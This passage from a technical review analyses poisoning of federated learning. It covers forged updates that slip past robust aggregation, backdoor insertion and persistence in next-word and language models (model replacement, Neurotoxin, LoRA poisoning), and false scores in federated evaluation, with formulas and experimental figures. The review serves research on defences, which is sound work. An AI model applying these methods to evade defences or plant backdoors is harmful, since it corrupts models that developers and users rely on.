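$$\max_{\Delta^{*}}\;\bigl\lVert A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h,\Delta^{*},\dots,\Delta^{*})-A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_h)\bigr\rVert ,$$

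subject to $\Delta^{*}$ passing the filter. Many attacks solve it with a forged update of the form $\Delta^{*}=b+\gamma p$. Here $b$ is an estimate of the average honest update, $p$ is a harmful direction, and $\gamma$ determines how far the attacker goes in that direction. The attacks differ mainly in how they choose $p$ and $\gamma$.

The attack in "A Little Is Enough" (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) keeps forged values within the normal spread of honest ones. For each parameter, the attacker calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates and sends $\mu + z\sigma$, with a small $z$. Xie and colleagues tested the attack with $z = 0.74$. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 23% of them are larger than the forged value, so a filter is unlikely to reject it. But all the attackers push in the same direction, so if they make up a sixth of the clients,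 they shift the average by about $0.12\sigma$. This reverses a parameter's change if the honest mean is $-0.1\sigma$, and honest means are often small compared with the spread when clients' data are uneven.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for particular aggregation rules, including Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. The attacker moves an honest update in a harmful direction and searches for the largest distance at which Krum still selects it. The attacker then places other updates near the first one so that it has plenty of close neighbours.

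Their attack on the trimmed mean works even when the server discards every forged value. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, removes the largest and smallest ones, and averages the rest. If honest training would lower a parameter, the attackers send values three to four standard deviations above the mean. Suppose eight honest clients send −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, which average −0.15, and two attackers each send 0.4. The server removes the two largest values, which are forged, and the two smallest, which are honest. The remaining six average about −0.08, so the attackers have nearly halved the change.

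Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) designed two attacks to work without knowledge of the server's rule. In Min-Max, the forged update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum limits the sum of squared distances from the forged update to all the honest ones, which may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update. In both attacks, the attacker searches for the largest $\gamma$ that meets the condition.

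These conditions allow forged updates to lie farther from the average than it seems. A model has thousands or millions of parameters, so random differences between honest clients point in directions nearly at right angles to one another. If each honest update lies a distance $r$ from the average, in a direction perpendicular to the others, any two of them are $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. A forged update can then also lie a distance $r$ from the average without breaking the Min-Max condition. When the server averages the updates, the honest differences largely cancel out, but the forged ones add up because they all point the same way.

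When clients' data differ, honest updates are farther apart, which gives the attacker even more room. Xie and colleagues found that the older attacks worked less well against the defences when clients' data were similar.

Xie and colleagues also compared the older attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten categories. There were again 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones. They call this 20%, relative to the genuine clients, but it is about 17% of all clients. The server picked 10% of clients per round. They gave these attacks an unrealistic advantage by letting the attacker see all the genuine updates, and Fang and colleagues' attack also used knowledge of the server's rule. The table shows the percentage of test photos that the model misclassified. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates.

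| Attack | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 34.7 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 34.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| Fang and colleagues | 72.1 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 58.0 |
| Min-Max | 95.0 | 49.0 | 44.8 | 62.9 |
| Min-Sum | 50.9 | 49.0 | 40.6 | 43.2 |

The "A Little Is Enough" attack did almost no harm here, even when the server simply averaged the updates. The other attacks raised the error rate by about 6 to 28 percentage points when the server used one of the three defences. Without any attack, the model already misclassified a third of the photos.

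The distance between the poisoned and the honest result is only an indirect measure of the damage. A model can still work after a large parameter change in some directions but fail after a small change in others. For the same reason, a defence that guarantees a small change in the parameters doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, as Xie and colleagues point out. The attack of Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) targets the error more directly. The attacker adjusts the parameters to increase the model's error on ordinary data, then rescales the resulting update so that it passes the filter.

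### Fake clients and updates that add up

The attacks in the table depend on information about honest updates, which usually requires compromised clients. MPAF, which Cao and Gong published in 2022, works with fake clients and needs only the models that the server sends out. The attacker picks a bad model $w'$, for example one with random parameters, and in each round every fake client sends

$$\Delta^{*}_t=\lambda\,(w'-w_t),$$

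with a very large $\lambda$, such as a million. The fake clients thus keep pulling the shared model towards the bad one.

In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, MPAF raised the error rate to 67.7% against the trimmed mean and to 90.0% against norm bounding, but had no effect on Multi-Krum. Norm bounding shortened the enormous updates but didn't change their direction, while Multi-Krum could discard them. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) also uses fake participants, in this case to attack a system that predicts mobile network traffic. It assumes that real base stations are hard to attack, so it adds fake ones.

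Xie and colleagues noticed that many attacks achieve little because their forged updates raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next. They trained a model on MNIST with the trimmed mean and compared the forged updates from successive rounds. Under MPAF, the updates changed direction for more than 35% of the parameters each time. Under the attack of Fang and colleagues, the figure was about 10% for roughly the first 1,000 rounds, when the model performed badly. It later rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

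Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by pushing the model in the same random direction throughout training. Before training begins, the attacker randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each parameter, and this list, $s$, sets the direction. The direction doesn't have to be especially harmful, because an accurate model becomes almost useless if it moves far enough in a random direction. Taking 6,000 equal steps in the same direction would move the model 6,000 step lengths, while taking them in unrelated directions would typically move it only about 77, the square root of 6,000.

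The attacker still has to decide how much to change each parameter. In round $t$, every fake client sends

$$\Delta^{*}_t=c_t\,\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert\;v_t\odot s ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The length $\lVert w_t-w_{t-1}\rVert$ is how far the shared model moved in the previous round, so the forged updates grow and shrink with normal training. The list $v_t$ sets the relative sizes of the changes. To estimate it, the attacker takes the model's last change and subtracts his own update, scaled to the same length. What remains roughly reflects the honest clients, and he copies its sizes but not its signs.

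The factor $c_t$ starts at 8. The attacker counts how many parameters have moved in the direction given by $s$ over the last 50 rounds. If the server has filtered out his updates, about half should match by chance. In a model with a million parameters, a match of about 50.12% is enough to show at the 1% level that his updates are getting through. If the count isn't clearly above half, he multiplies $c_t$ by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5. He can therefore adapt to a defence without knowing what it is.

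On CIFAR-10, PoisonedFL raised the error rate to 90%, the level of random guessing, with a plain average and with all three defences in the table. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, it raised the error rate by 15.8 to 90.7 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model did about as badly as guessing or worse. With only 5% as many fake clients as genuine ones, it still broke all the defences on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME, which groups similar models and discards suspicious groups.

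The method assumes that the attacker sees the model in every round. This is realistic in the experiment, where 240 fake clients each have a 10% chance of selection and about 24 take part each time. An attacker who controls 0.01% of phones would rarely see the model if rounds are small, so he would have trouble measuring the last change and setting $c_t$. This would matter less against the median, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, where a fixed, enormous scaling factor did about as much damage. A bigger problem for the attacker is that nearly all the rounds in between would contain only honest updates.

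### Compromised devices that never communicate

In XFED, the attack of Mouri and colleagues, each compromised device first calculates an honest update $b$ from its own data and then pushes it backwards:

$$\Delta^{*}=b-\mu\,\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}.$$

If $\mu$ is smaller than the length of $b$, the result is a shortened honest update. If $\mu$ is larger, the result points in the opposite direction to the honest update.

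To choose $\mu$, the device calculates each parameter's median change between successive shared models and the median distance from that median. It adds four times this distance to the median change for each parameter, then calculates the length of the resulting vector. Mouri and colleagues reason that the shared model takes larger steps when honest updates are larger or more spread out, so its past steps indicate how much deviation the server will tolerate. A common statistical rule treats a value as an outlier only when it is at least about 5.2 such distances from the median, so a factor of four should stay below the limit.

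The devices don't have to agree on a direction because each reverses what it has learned. If their data are similar, their honest updates are similar too, and so are the reversed ones. Most of the experiments used evenly distributed data, which suits the attack. In a test on shopping records, the attack still worked when the data were uneven, but it reduced accuracy by less, partly because the model was less accurate to begin with.

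One experiment used naturally uneven data, recorded by motion sensors in the phones of 30 people. Each person was a client, and six were attackers. The model had to recognize activities such as walking, sitting and lying down. When the server took a plain average of the updates, XFED reduced the model's accuracy by 60.1 percentage points, from 97.0%. The loss was 12.2 points when the server used the median and 1.8 points when it used FLTrust.

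The main MNIST experiment had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL in this experiment, using fake clients, and their results differed greatly from those of Xie and colleagues. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Defence | PoisonedFL, tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, tested by Mouri and colleagues | XFED, tested by Mouri and colleagues |
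|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |

Xie and colleagues trained for 6,000 rounds on uneven data, while Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds on even data. An attack that accumulates small shifts has far more time to work in 6,000 rounds. Mouri and colleagues also say that PoisonedFL is highly sensitive to its settings and works poorly in cross-silo systems. Each team had more reason to tune its own attack than the other's. The results show that a defence can fail in one setting and hold in another against the same attack, but they don't show which attack is stronger in general.

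Mouri and colleagues' MNIST results are more mixed than their claim that XFED beats the other attacks by a wide margin in almost all cases. The attack of Fang and colleagues did more damage with a plain average (85.2 points), the median (14.3) and the trimmed mean (21.3), though their attacker knew the server's rule. XFED did much better against FLAME and other defences that look for outliers. Mouri and colleagues attribute this to its careful choice of $\mu$, which keeps the forged updates from looking like outliers.

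These XFED results all assume that 20% of clients are malicious. On MNIST, 5% was enough to break several of the outlier-based defences, including FLAME. The researchers also simulated a cross-device system of 50,000 clients, with the server picking 500 per round. XFED again did more damage than the other attacks in almost all cases except against FLTrust, but an attacker would have to compromise 10,000 devices to control 20% of such a system.

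## How is a hidden behaviour put into the model, and how long does it last?

Developers test each new version of a model on ordinary data, so they notice when its accuracy drops. A backdoor hardly affects the result of such a test. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) taught an image classifier to label green cars as birds. Only 30 of the 60,000 photos in the CIFAR-10 collection show green cars. Even if the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy on the whole collection falls by 0.05 percentage points. Most of the untargeted attacks on the same collection lowered accuracy far more.

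A tester could find a backdoor by trying inputs that contain its trigger, the feature that sets it off, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that developers are unlikely to detect backdoors in general with any method that finishes in a reasonable time. A crude backdoor may still be easy to find. In some defences, clients test each new model on their own data and vote on it.

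Large models also have spare capacity beyond what their main task needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put ten backdoors into a next-word prediction model at once, each making it complete a particular sentence with a chosen word. Immediately after insertion, each backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, and the model's accuracy on its main task fell by less than 1%.

### Replacing the model in a single round

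The attacker first trains a model $x$ that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. He then tries to make the server adopt it. If the server takes a plain average of $m$ equally weighted updates, one client can set that average to any value, as in an untargeted attack. For the new model $w_{t+1}$ to equal $x$, the average has to be $x-w_t$, so the attacker, as client $m$, would send

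$$\Delta_m=m\,(x-w_t)-\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Delta_k .$$

He doesn't know the honest updates in the last term. But once the model has nearly finished learning, they point in different directions and largely cancel out, so he can ignore them and send $m\,(x-w_t)$. The new model is then

$$w_{t+1}=x+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Delta_k .$$

If ten clients send updates, the attacker multiplies the difference between the desired and the current model by ten, and averaging then divides it by ten. Suppose a parameter is 2.0, the attacker wants 2.5, and the nine honest updates add up to 0.1. The attacker sends an update of 5.0, the average is 0.51, and the parameter becomes 2.51. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this method model replacement.

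The attacker must multiply his update by a larger factor if the server applies only part of the average. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiment, ten clients took part in each round and the server applied a tenth of their average, so the factor was 100. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each time he takes part and check whether the backdoor works. Using too large a factor did not ruin the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

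To train $x$, the researchers mixed 20 backdoor images into each batch of 64, so that the model learned the backdoor without forgetting its main task. For the next-word model, they replaced the ends of text passages with a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is delicious" and trained only on the last word. In both cases, the attacker's client trained in smaller steps than honest clients, which kept $x$ close to the current model.

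The next-word model learned from the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary text. Poisoning one client's training data without enlarging its update did not create a backdoor.

An attacker with more clients gets more chances to insert the backdoor. In the image experiment, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the next-word experiment, model replacement with 0.01% of clients (about 8 people) made the backdoor work half of the time, averaged over 100 rounds. For a similar effect, data poisoning would need 400 clients according to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' introduction, or 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) according to their results.

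### What a length limit does to the attack

Model replacement works only if the server accepts an update many times longer than the step the attacker wants the model to take. Norm bounding removes this advantage. Let $L$ be the longest update the server allows and $d=\lVert x-w_t\rVert$ the distance from the current model to the desired one. The server shortens the forged update to length $L$, and averaging then divides it by $m$. The attacker therefore moves the model only

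$$\frac{L}{m\,d}$$

of the way to $x$. If $L$ is the length of a typical honest update and $x$ is about that far away, then $L=d$ and the fraction is $1/m$, or one tenth with ten clients. In the example above, a limit of 0.5 would shorten the update of 5.0 to 0.5, and the parameter would end up at 2.06 instead of 2.51. With 5,000 clients per round, the attacker would cover one five-thousandth of the distance.

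*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten compromised clients, all in the same round. The backdoor worked on 99.4% of test images when the server took a plain average and on none when it used norm bounding. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) notes that industrial systems widely use norm bounding. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice.

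An attacker who knows the limit can adapt to it. If the server checks only the length, he trains his model as he likes and scales the update to exactly the permitted length. If the server also looks for other oddities, he can train his model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on ordinary and backdoor examples and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the update less conspicuous but usually weakens the backdoor. This method, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call constrain-and-scale, assumes that the attacker knows how the server checks updates.

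The attacker can also choose a backdoor that needs only a small change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, using a factor of 80, needed an update of length 53.3 to teach the model "pasta from Astoria is delicious". Replacing "delicious" with the rare word "palatable" raised the length to 89.5. Replacing "is" with "tastes" instead lowered it to 26.7, because "tastes" is much rarer than "is" and the model had less to unlearn. The easiest backdoors therefore attach a common word to a rare beginning.

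### Dividing the trigger among devices

When each update is limited, an attacker can gain influence by using more devices. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), short for "distributed backdoor attack", also divides the trigger among the devices. Suppose the trigger consists of four short bars in one corner of a picture. Each of four devices adds a different bar to some of its training images and gives them the attacker's label. Once the model is in use, the attacker shows it a picture with all four bars to activate the hidden behaviour. No device has trained on the full trigger, so each update should look less suspicious.

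The divided-trigger attack became a standard test for defences, and researchers credited it with stronger, longer-lasting and less detectable backdoors than a single attacker could create. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK* that this comparison changes both the trigger, which is split, and the number of attackers, which rises from one to four. None of the 19 studies they reviewed compared a divided trigger with a complete one while keeping the attackers the same.

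Lian and colleagues tested the effects of adding attackers and of dividing the trigger among them in 875 training runs with image classifiers. Using four or more attackers instead of one raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the divided and undivided versions had the same tuning.

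They also recreated the original attack, in which four clients send enlarged updates one after another. After 100 rounds of honest training, the divided trigger still worked 8.5 points more often than the trigger of a single client that had attacked once, which agrees with the original claim. But four clients that each used the whole trigger beat the client that attacked once by 22.8 points. One client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so the benefit came from attacking four times.

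Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. With one piece in each corner of the picture, the split trigger beat the complete one by up to 18.5 points after 100 honest rounds. At the median, models trained on separate pieces responded to their most effective single piece 86% as often as to the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. A developer who removes a backdoor and then tests only the full trigger could therefore miss pieces that still work.

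### Why a backdoor fades

After the attacker stops, honest clients continue to train the model and gradually overwrite the backdoor. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, illustrate this with the example of a backdoor that depends on a single parameter, which the attacker has raised. If the ordinary task also uses that parameter, honest updates in each later round may lower it again.

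A backdoor can stop working quickly. In one experiment with a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor worked less than half the time after 11 training rounds with only honest devices, and not at all after 24. If 10,000 rounds take ten days, the upper end of the range Avent and colleagues give for a consumer application, 11 rounds take about a quarter of an hour.

A backdoor tends to last longer if the attacker inserts it later in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word model for 10,000 rounds and inserted backdoors at different points. Backdoors from the very early rounds disappeared quickly, because the model was still learning common patterns and the updates from honest devices were large and similar. Backdoors inserted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last much longer, because by then the honest devices' updates largely cancelled each other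 out.

Dao and colleagues found that if the server applies more of each round's average update to the shared model, the attacker can insert a backdoor sooner, but honest training also removes it sooner.

Fading affects only the copy that is still in training. If developers release a version with the backdoor, the backdoor stays on users' phones until they install a new version. The attacker therefore needs the backdoor to be present when the developers choose a version to release. Wen and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't know how many rounds training will last, so he has a reason to make the backdoor as durable as possible.

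### Rare inputs and parameters that seldom change

An attacker can make a backdoor last by choosing inputs that honest clients seldom hold. *Attack of the Tails* calls this an edge-case backdoor. The inputs look easy to classify but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Zhang and colleagues labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and handwritten sevens from a Swedish collection as ones. Honest clients have few such pictures, so they do little to correct the error.

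Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already seen this effect when their backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall worked better than the one for green cars, which they thought were closer to what honest clients had in their data. But a rare input also comes up rarely in use, so the backdoor will affect few people unless the attacker can spread the input himself or picks one he expects to become common, like the name of a new product.

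Neurotoxin, the method of Zhang and colleagues, lets the attacker use more common triggers. It relies on the observation that most of the change in a round of honest training falls on a small share of the parameters. The attacker finds the parameters of the shared model that changed most in the previous round, for example the top 1%. As he trains the backdoor, he sets his own changes to these parameters to zero after every step. The backdoor therefore depends on parameters that honest clients are unlikely to change.

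Zhang and colleagues defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack during which it works at least half the time. The table shows lifespans for next-word models trained on Reddit posts. Most triggers made the model complete a phrase with an insult about people of a certain skin colour. The server limited the length of updates in all the experiments.

| Experiment | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
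|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round instead of 10 | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin helped most with the shortest of the three triggers, a single common word that many honest clients use. Its advantage shrank when the server added a little random noise to the model. The Neurotoxin backdoor then lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, while the ordinary backdoor lasted 13 instead of 17. Honest training already disturbs the parameters behind an ordinary backdoor, but noise also disturbs the ones that Neurotoxin uses.

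These attackers took part often. They had one client in each of at least 40 rounds, because the ordinary attack needed that many rounds to work every time with all the triggers. An attacker with 0.01% of devices would take part in about one round in 200 if each round had 50 clients. At that rate, appearing 40 times would take about 8,000 rounds, and the average gap between appearances would be longer than any lifespan in the table. The attacker would also have trouble finding the parameters to avoid, because this requires knowing how the model changed in the previous round, and they would rarely have devices in two rounds in a row.

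Even so, the experiment with 100 clients per round shows that an attacker can succeed with a small share of all updates if they are sent at the right time. The attacker sent only 150 of the 300,000 updates, or 0.05%.

Wen and colleagues tested an attacker who takes part at irregular intervals. Before sending an update, he simulates the next few rounds, using his own data in place of other people's. He then adjusts the update so that the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation. In one experiment, he sent 100 of 20,000 updates, all at random times in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary attack. The attacker took part in about one in five of those first 500 rounds, much more often than someone with 0.01% of phones could expect to.

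### Published attacks under common conditions

Researchers rarely test backdoors in the same way, so their results are hard to compare. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed did not measure what happened after the attack stopped. Dao and colleagues rebuilt 14 attacks and 17 defences in one program, BackFed, so that they could be compared fairly.

Dao and colleagues found errors in the published attack code. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had converted the picture into the form the model uses, but a real attacker can change only the original picture. The code of A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to the current model, also allowed pixel values between −2 and 2, although valid values lie between 0 and 1. A3FL became much less effective once they corrected this.

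The code for another attack, 3DFed, contained a mistake in its version of DeepSight, a defence that groups similar updates. The mistake made the defence worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it, so a model could have scored well by memorising the examples. A3FL is the only attack for which Dao and colleagues state outright that an error had inflated the results.

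In the main experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of clients and the server picked clients at random. The attack began after the model had finished learning and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, so each client held a real person's writing. The table gives the results when the server used plain averaging. Success is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. IBA is another attack that adjusts its trigger to the model.

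| Trigger | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: success | FEMNIST: lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Divided among clients (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| Adjusted to the model (A3FL) | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| Adjusted to the model (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The lifespan counts only rounds with a success rate above 50%, so a lifespan of 0 doesn't always mean that the backdoor vanished at once. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor with rare inputs had a success rate of 46.6% when the attack ended. Dao and colleagues conclude that backdoors with rare inputs generally last longer than those with fixed patterns. Their results support this on FEMNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

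They think the divided trigger failed because clients were selected at random, whereas the original attack had all its clients take part together. Lian and colleagues also selected clients at random, yet on CIFAR-10 their divided trigger worked nearly as well as the complete one by the end of the attack. On simpler images it often failed when the malicious clients made only two passes through their data per round, but usually worked with four or six. Too little training on each device may therefore explain part of the failure on FEMNIST.

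IBA's final success rate overstates what the poisoning achieved, because its trigger partly exploits weaknesses that the model already has. On CIFAR-10, the trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any malicious updates.

Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's benefit depends on whether the malicious clients train on the same data. If each client uses its own data, they avoid different parameters and push the model in different directions, and honest training removes the backdoor more easily. This would probably happen with malware on real phones unless the attacker sent the same training examples to every phone.

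The 10% share in BackFed is 100 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for data poisoning in a large system, and 1,000 times their 0.01% limit for forged updates. BackFed is therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how they would affect a keyboard with a billion users.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model, which means adapting an already trained model to a new task. Often they train only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest unchanged, so each client has much less to send. LoRA is a popular method that works this way.

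An attacker who can tamper with the model before fine-tuning begins may not need any compromised clients. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that puts a backdoor into the base model and carries it over into the federated system. Other researchers attached backdoors to rare words by altering the lists of numbers that represent those words in the model. The survey criticises backdoor research for its strong assumptions, narrow experiments and too little attention to practical use.

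Dao and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Fifty of 660,120 users took part in each training round, and the attacker controlled 10% of all users. For 200 rounds, the attacker's clients used model replacement to make ALBERT classify any tweet as positive if it began with a certain sentence. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, even 200 rounds after the attack stopped. ALBERT's ordinary accuracy fell by more than 3% at first and then recovered.

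A next-word model trained on Reddit posts gave similar results, whereas the ordinary backdoor of Zhang and colleagues had faded within 11 rounds on the same kind of model. But the attacker in Dao and colleagues' experiment had more favourable conditions. He controlled far more clients, sent enlarged updates, and used a trigger phrase that few honest users would write, "pasta from Astoria tastes".

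Honest clients can also introduce a backdoor if someone has poisoned their data. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2026) spread poisoned examples among the honest clients of a model being trained to follow instructions. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, even though the poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data. Existing defences missed the attack because they are designed to detect malicious clients. When every client has a few poisoned examples, no single update stands out, and the part the updates have in common remains after averaging.

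It is hard to judge from this how few poisoned examples would be enough. Nearly 10% of all training data is a lot to plant on personal devices, but planting that much may be feasible if organisations take their training examples from the same public collection. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for federated fine-tuning, describes the effect of backdoors there as underexplored.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough on phones

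The figure is much smaller for central training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

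About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so its poisoned share was far lower, at about 0.00016%. This contradicted the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. The finding covers a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and larger models or more complicated backdoors might need more documents.

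The number doesn't carry over directly to federated learning. In central training, the developers' software processes the whole collection, including all 250 documents. On phones, a document has no effect unless the server picks the phone that holds it. Suppose a billion phones are available and the server picks 5,000 at random in each of 10,000 rounds. Each phone then has about a 5% chance of taking part. If 250 phones hold one poisoned document each, an average of 12 or 13 of the documents will be used. If one phone holds all 250, there is a 95% chance that none will be used.

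The effect of each document also depends on how the documents are spread across phones. If the server gives all clients equal weight and limits the length of their updates, 250 documents on one phone produce a single update, which counts for one five-thousandth of the round. On 250 different phones, they influence more updates, but each phone also trains on its owner's ordinary text. Central training also averages over many documents, but it doesn't limit the influence of any one person's documents.

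Poisoned documents scattered through a central training collection keep reinforcing the backdoor until training ends. Phones with poisoned text, however, may all take part early, leaving honest clients thousands of rounds to overwrite the backdoor.

An attacker who forges updates could need fewer poisoned contributions than the result for centrally trained models suggests, because a forged update can change the model far more than any document would. In an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single client created a backdoor in one round when the server did not limit the length of updates. The federated studies report shares of clients or data for models of a fixed size, so they cannot show whether a constant number of poisoned documents would also be enough as models and user numbers grow.

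## How can devices corrupt the data on which the model is tested?

In federated evaluation, devices test candidate models or settings on their own data and report the scores. An attacker can use this process to influence what developers release without falsifying any updates.

### How devices score a model

*Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google tested whether a keyboard's next-word model improves when each phone trains it further on its owner's text. Each phone divides its stored text by date, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. It trains a personal version of the shared model, compares the accuracy of the two models on the test text, and reports the difference. The server combines the reports into a histogram showing how many users gain or lose accuracy.

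The shared model predicted 16.6% of words correctly on average, and the personal versions reached 19% with the best training settings. More than 300,000 phones sent reports. Some choices between settings were close. One setting produced an average gain of 1.8 percentage points and another produced 1.5, but the second gave 39% of users a gain of over 2 points, compared with 29% for the first.

Apple used federated evaluation to tune how a news feed adapts to its reader. Paulik and colleagues adjusted settings such as how quickly an article loses priority as it ages. Each device tries many random settings on a record of the articles its owner opened or ignored, and reports the prediction error for each. The server groups similar settings and finds the group with the lowest error. In the next iteration, devices search only within that group's range.

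After six iterations, the prediction error was 86% lower. Apple then ran a live test, giving some users the new settings while others kept the old ones. Daily article views rose by 1.98%. A second tuning run, with a different definition of which articles a user had wanted to read, lowered the error by only 23% but raised views by almost as much, 1.87%. The devices' scores therefore predicted only roughly what users would do.

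### False data, forged scores and missed backdoors

An attacker who cannot change a device's software can still give it false test data, for example by tapping headlines at random in Apple's news feed, which can treat each tap as a sign of interest. False records tend to lower the scores of all candidate models. To favour one model, the attacker needs records that it gets right and the others get wrong, but unaltered software doesn't show him the candidates.

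False data are more useful to an attacker if they also influenced training. Google's phones took their training and test text from the same store. If a phone's store contains a rumour that someone has typed every day, a candidate model that has learned the rumour will score higher on that phone than one that hasn't.

An attacker who controls the software can skip the test and report any score. The server has little to check the score against, since an accuracy of 40% could be made up or could come from a user with an unusual vocabulary. Apple also removes user and device identifiers from the reports, which protects privacy but makes it hard for the server to recognise a device that has sent false scores before.

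A test can also miss a backdoor when no device is compromised. Suppose one phone in 1,000 has text containing the trigger, and the trigger affects 1% of the words in that phone's test. Even if the backdoor makes the model wrong on all of those words, the average accuracy across phones falls by at most 0.001 percentage points. Testing on more phones of the same kind makes the average more precise but doesn't make the drop larger.

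### How few devices can reverse a choice

Suppose that model A has a true average accuracy of 84% and model B 83%, and that 2% of devices report 0% for A and 100% for B. The server then calculates

$$A:\; 0.98\times 84 = 82.3\%, \qquad B:\; 0.98\times 83 + 0.02\times 100 = 83.3\%,$$

and picks the worse model.

Let $g$ be the true lead of the better model, $s$ the lead that lying devices report for the worse one, and $f$ the share of devices that lie. The worse model wins if $fs > (1-f)g$, which means

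$$f > \frac{g}{g+s}.$$

Here the gap $g$ between the models is 0.01 and $s$ is 1, so the attacker needs just under 1% of the devices. If he instead reports 74% for A and 93% for B to make the scores look plausible, he needs 5%.

The attacker needs fewer devices if the server weights each score by the number of test examples the device reports. If compromised devices report $c$ times as many examples as honest ones, $s$ in the formula becomes $cs$. Compromised devices that report 900 examples when honest ones have 100 could reverse the choice with a share of 0.11%.

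The two Google settings with average gains of 1.8 and 1.5 points were much closer together than A and B. If the server accepted any reported change between −100 and +100 points, an attacker could reverse their order by sending false reports from 0.15% of the phones, or about 450 of 300,000. However, the histogram would show a suspicious group of phones at each extreme. False reports of −10 and +10 points would stand out less, but the attacker would need about 4,400 phones.

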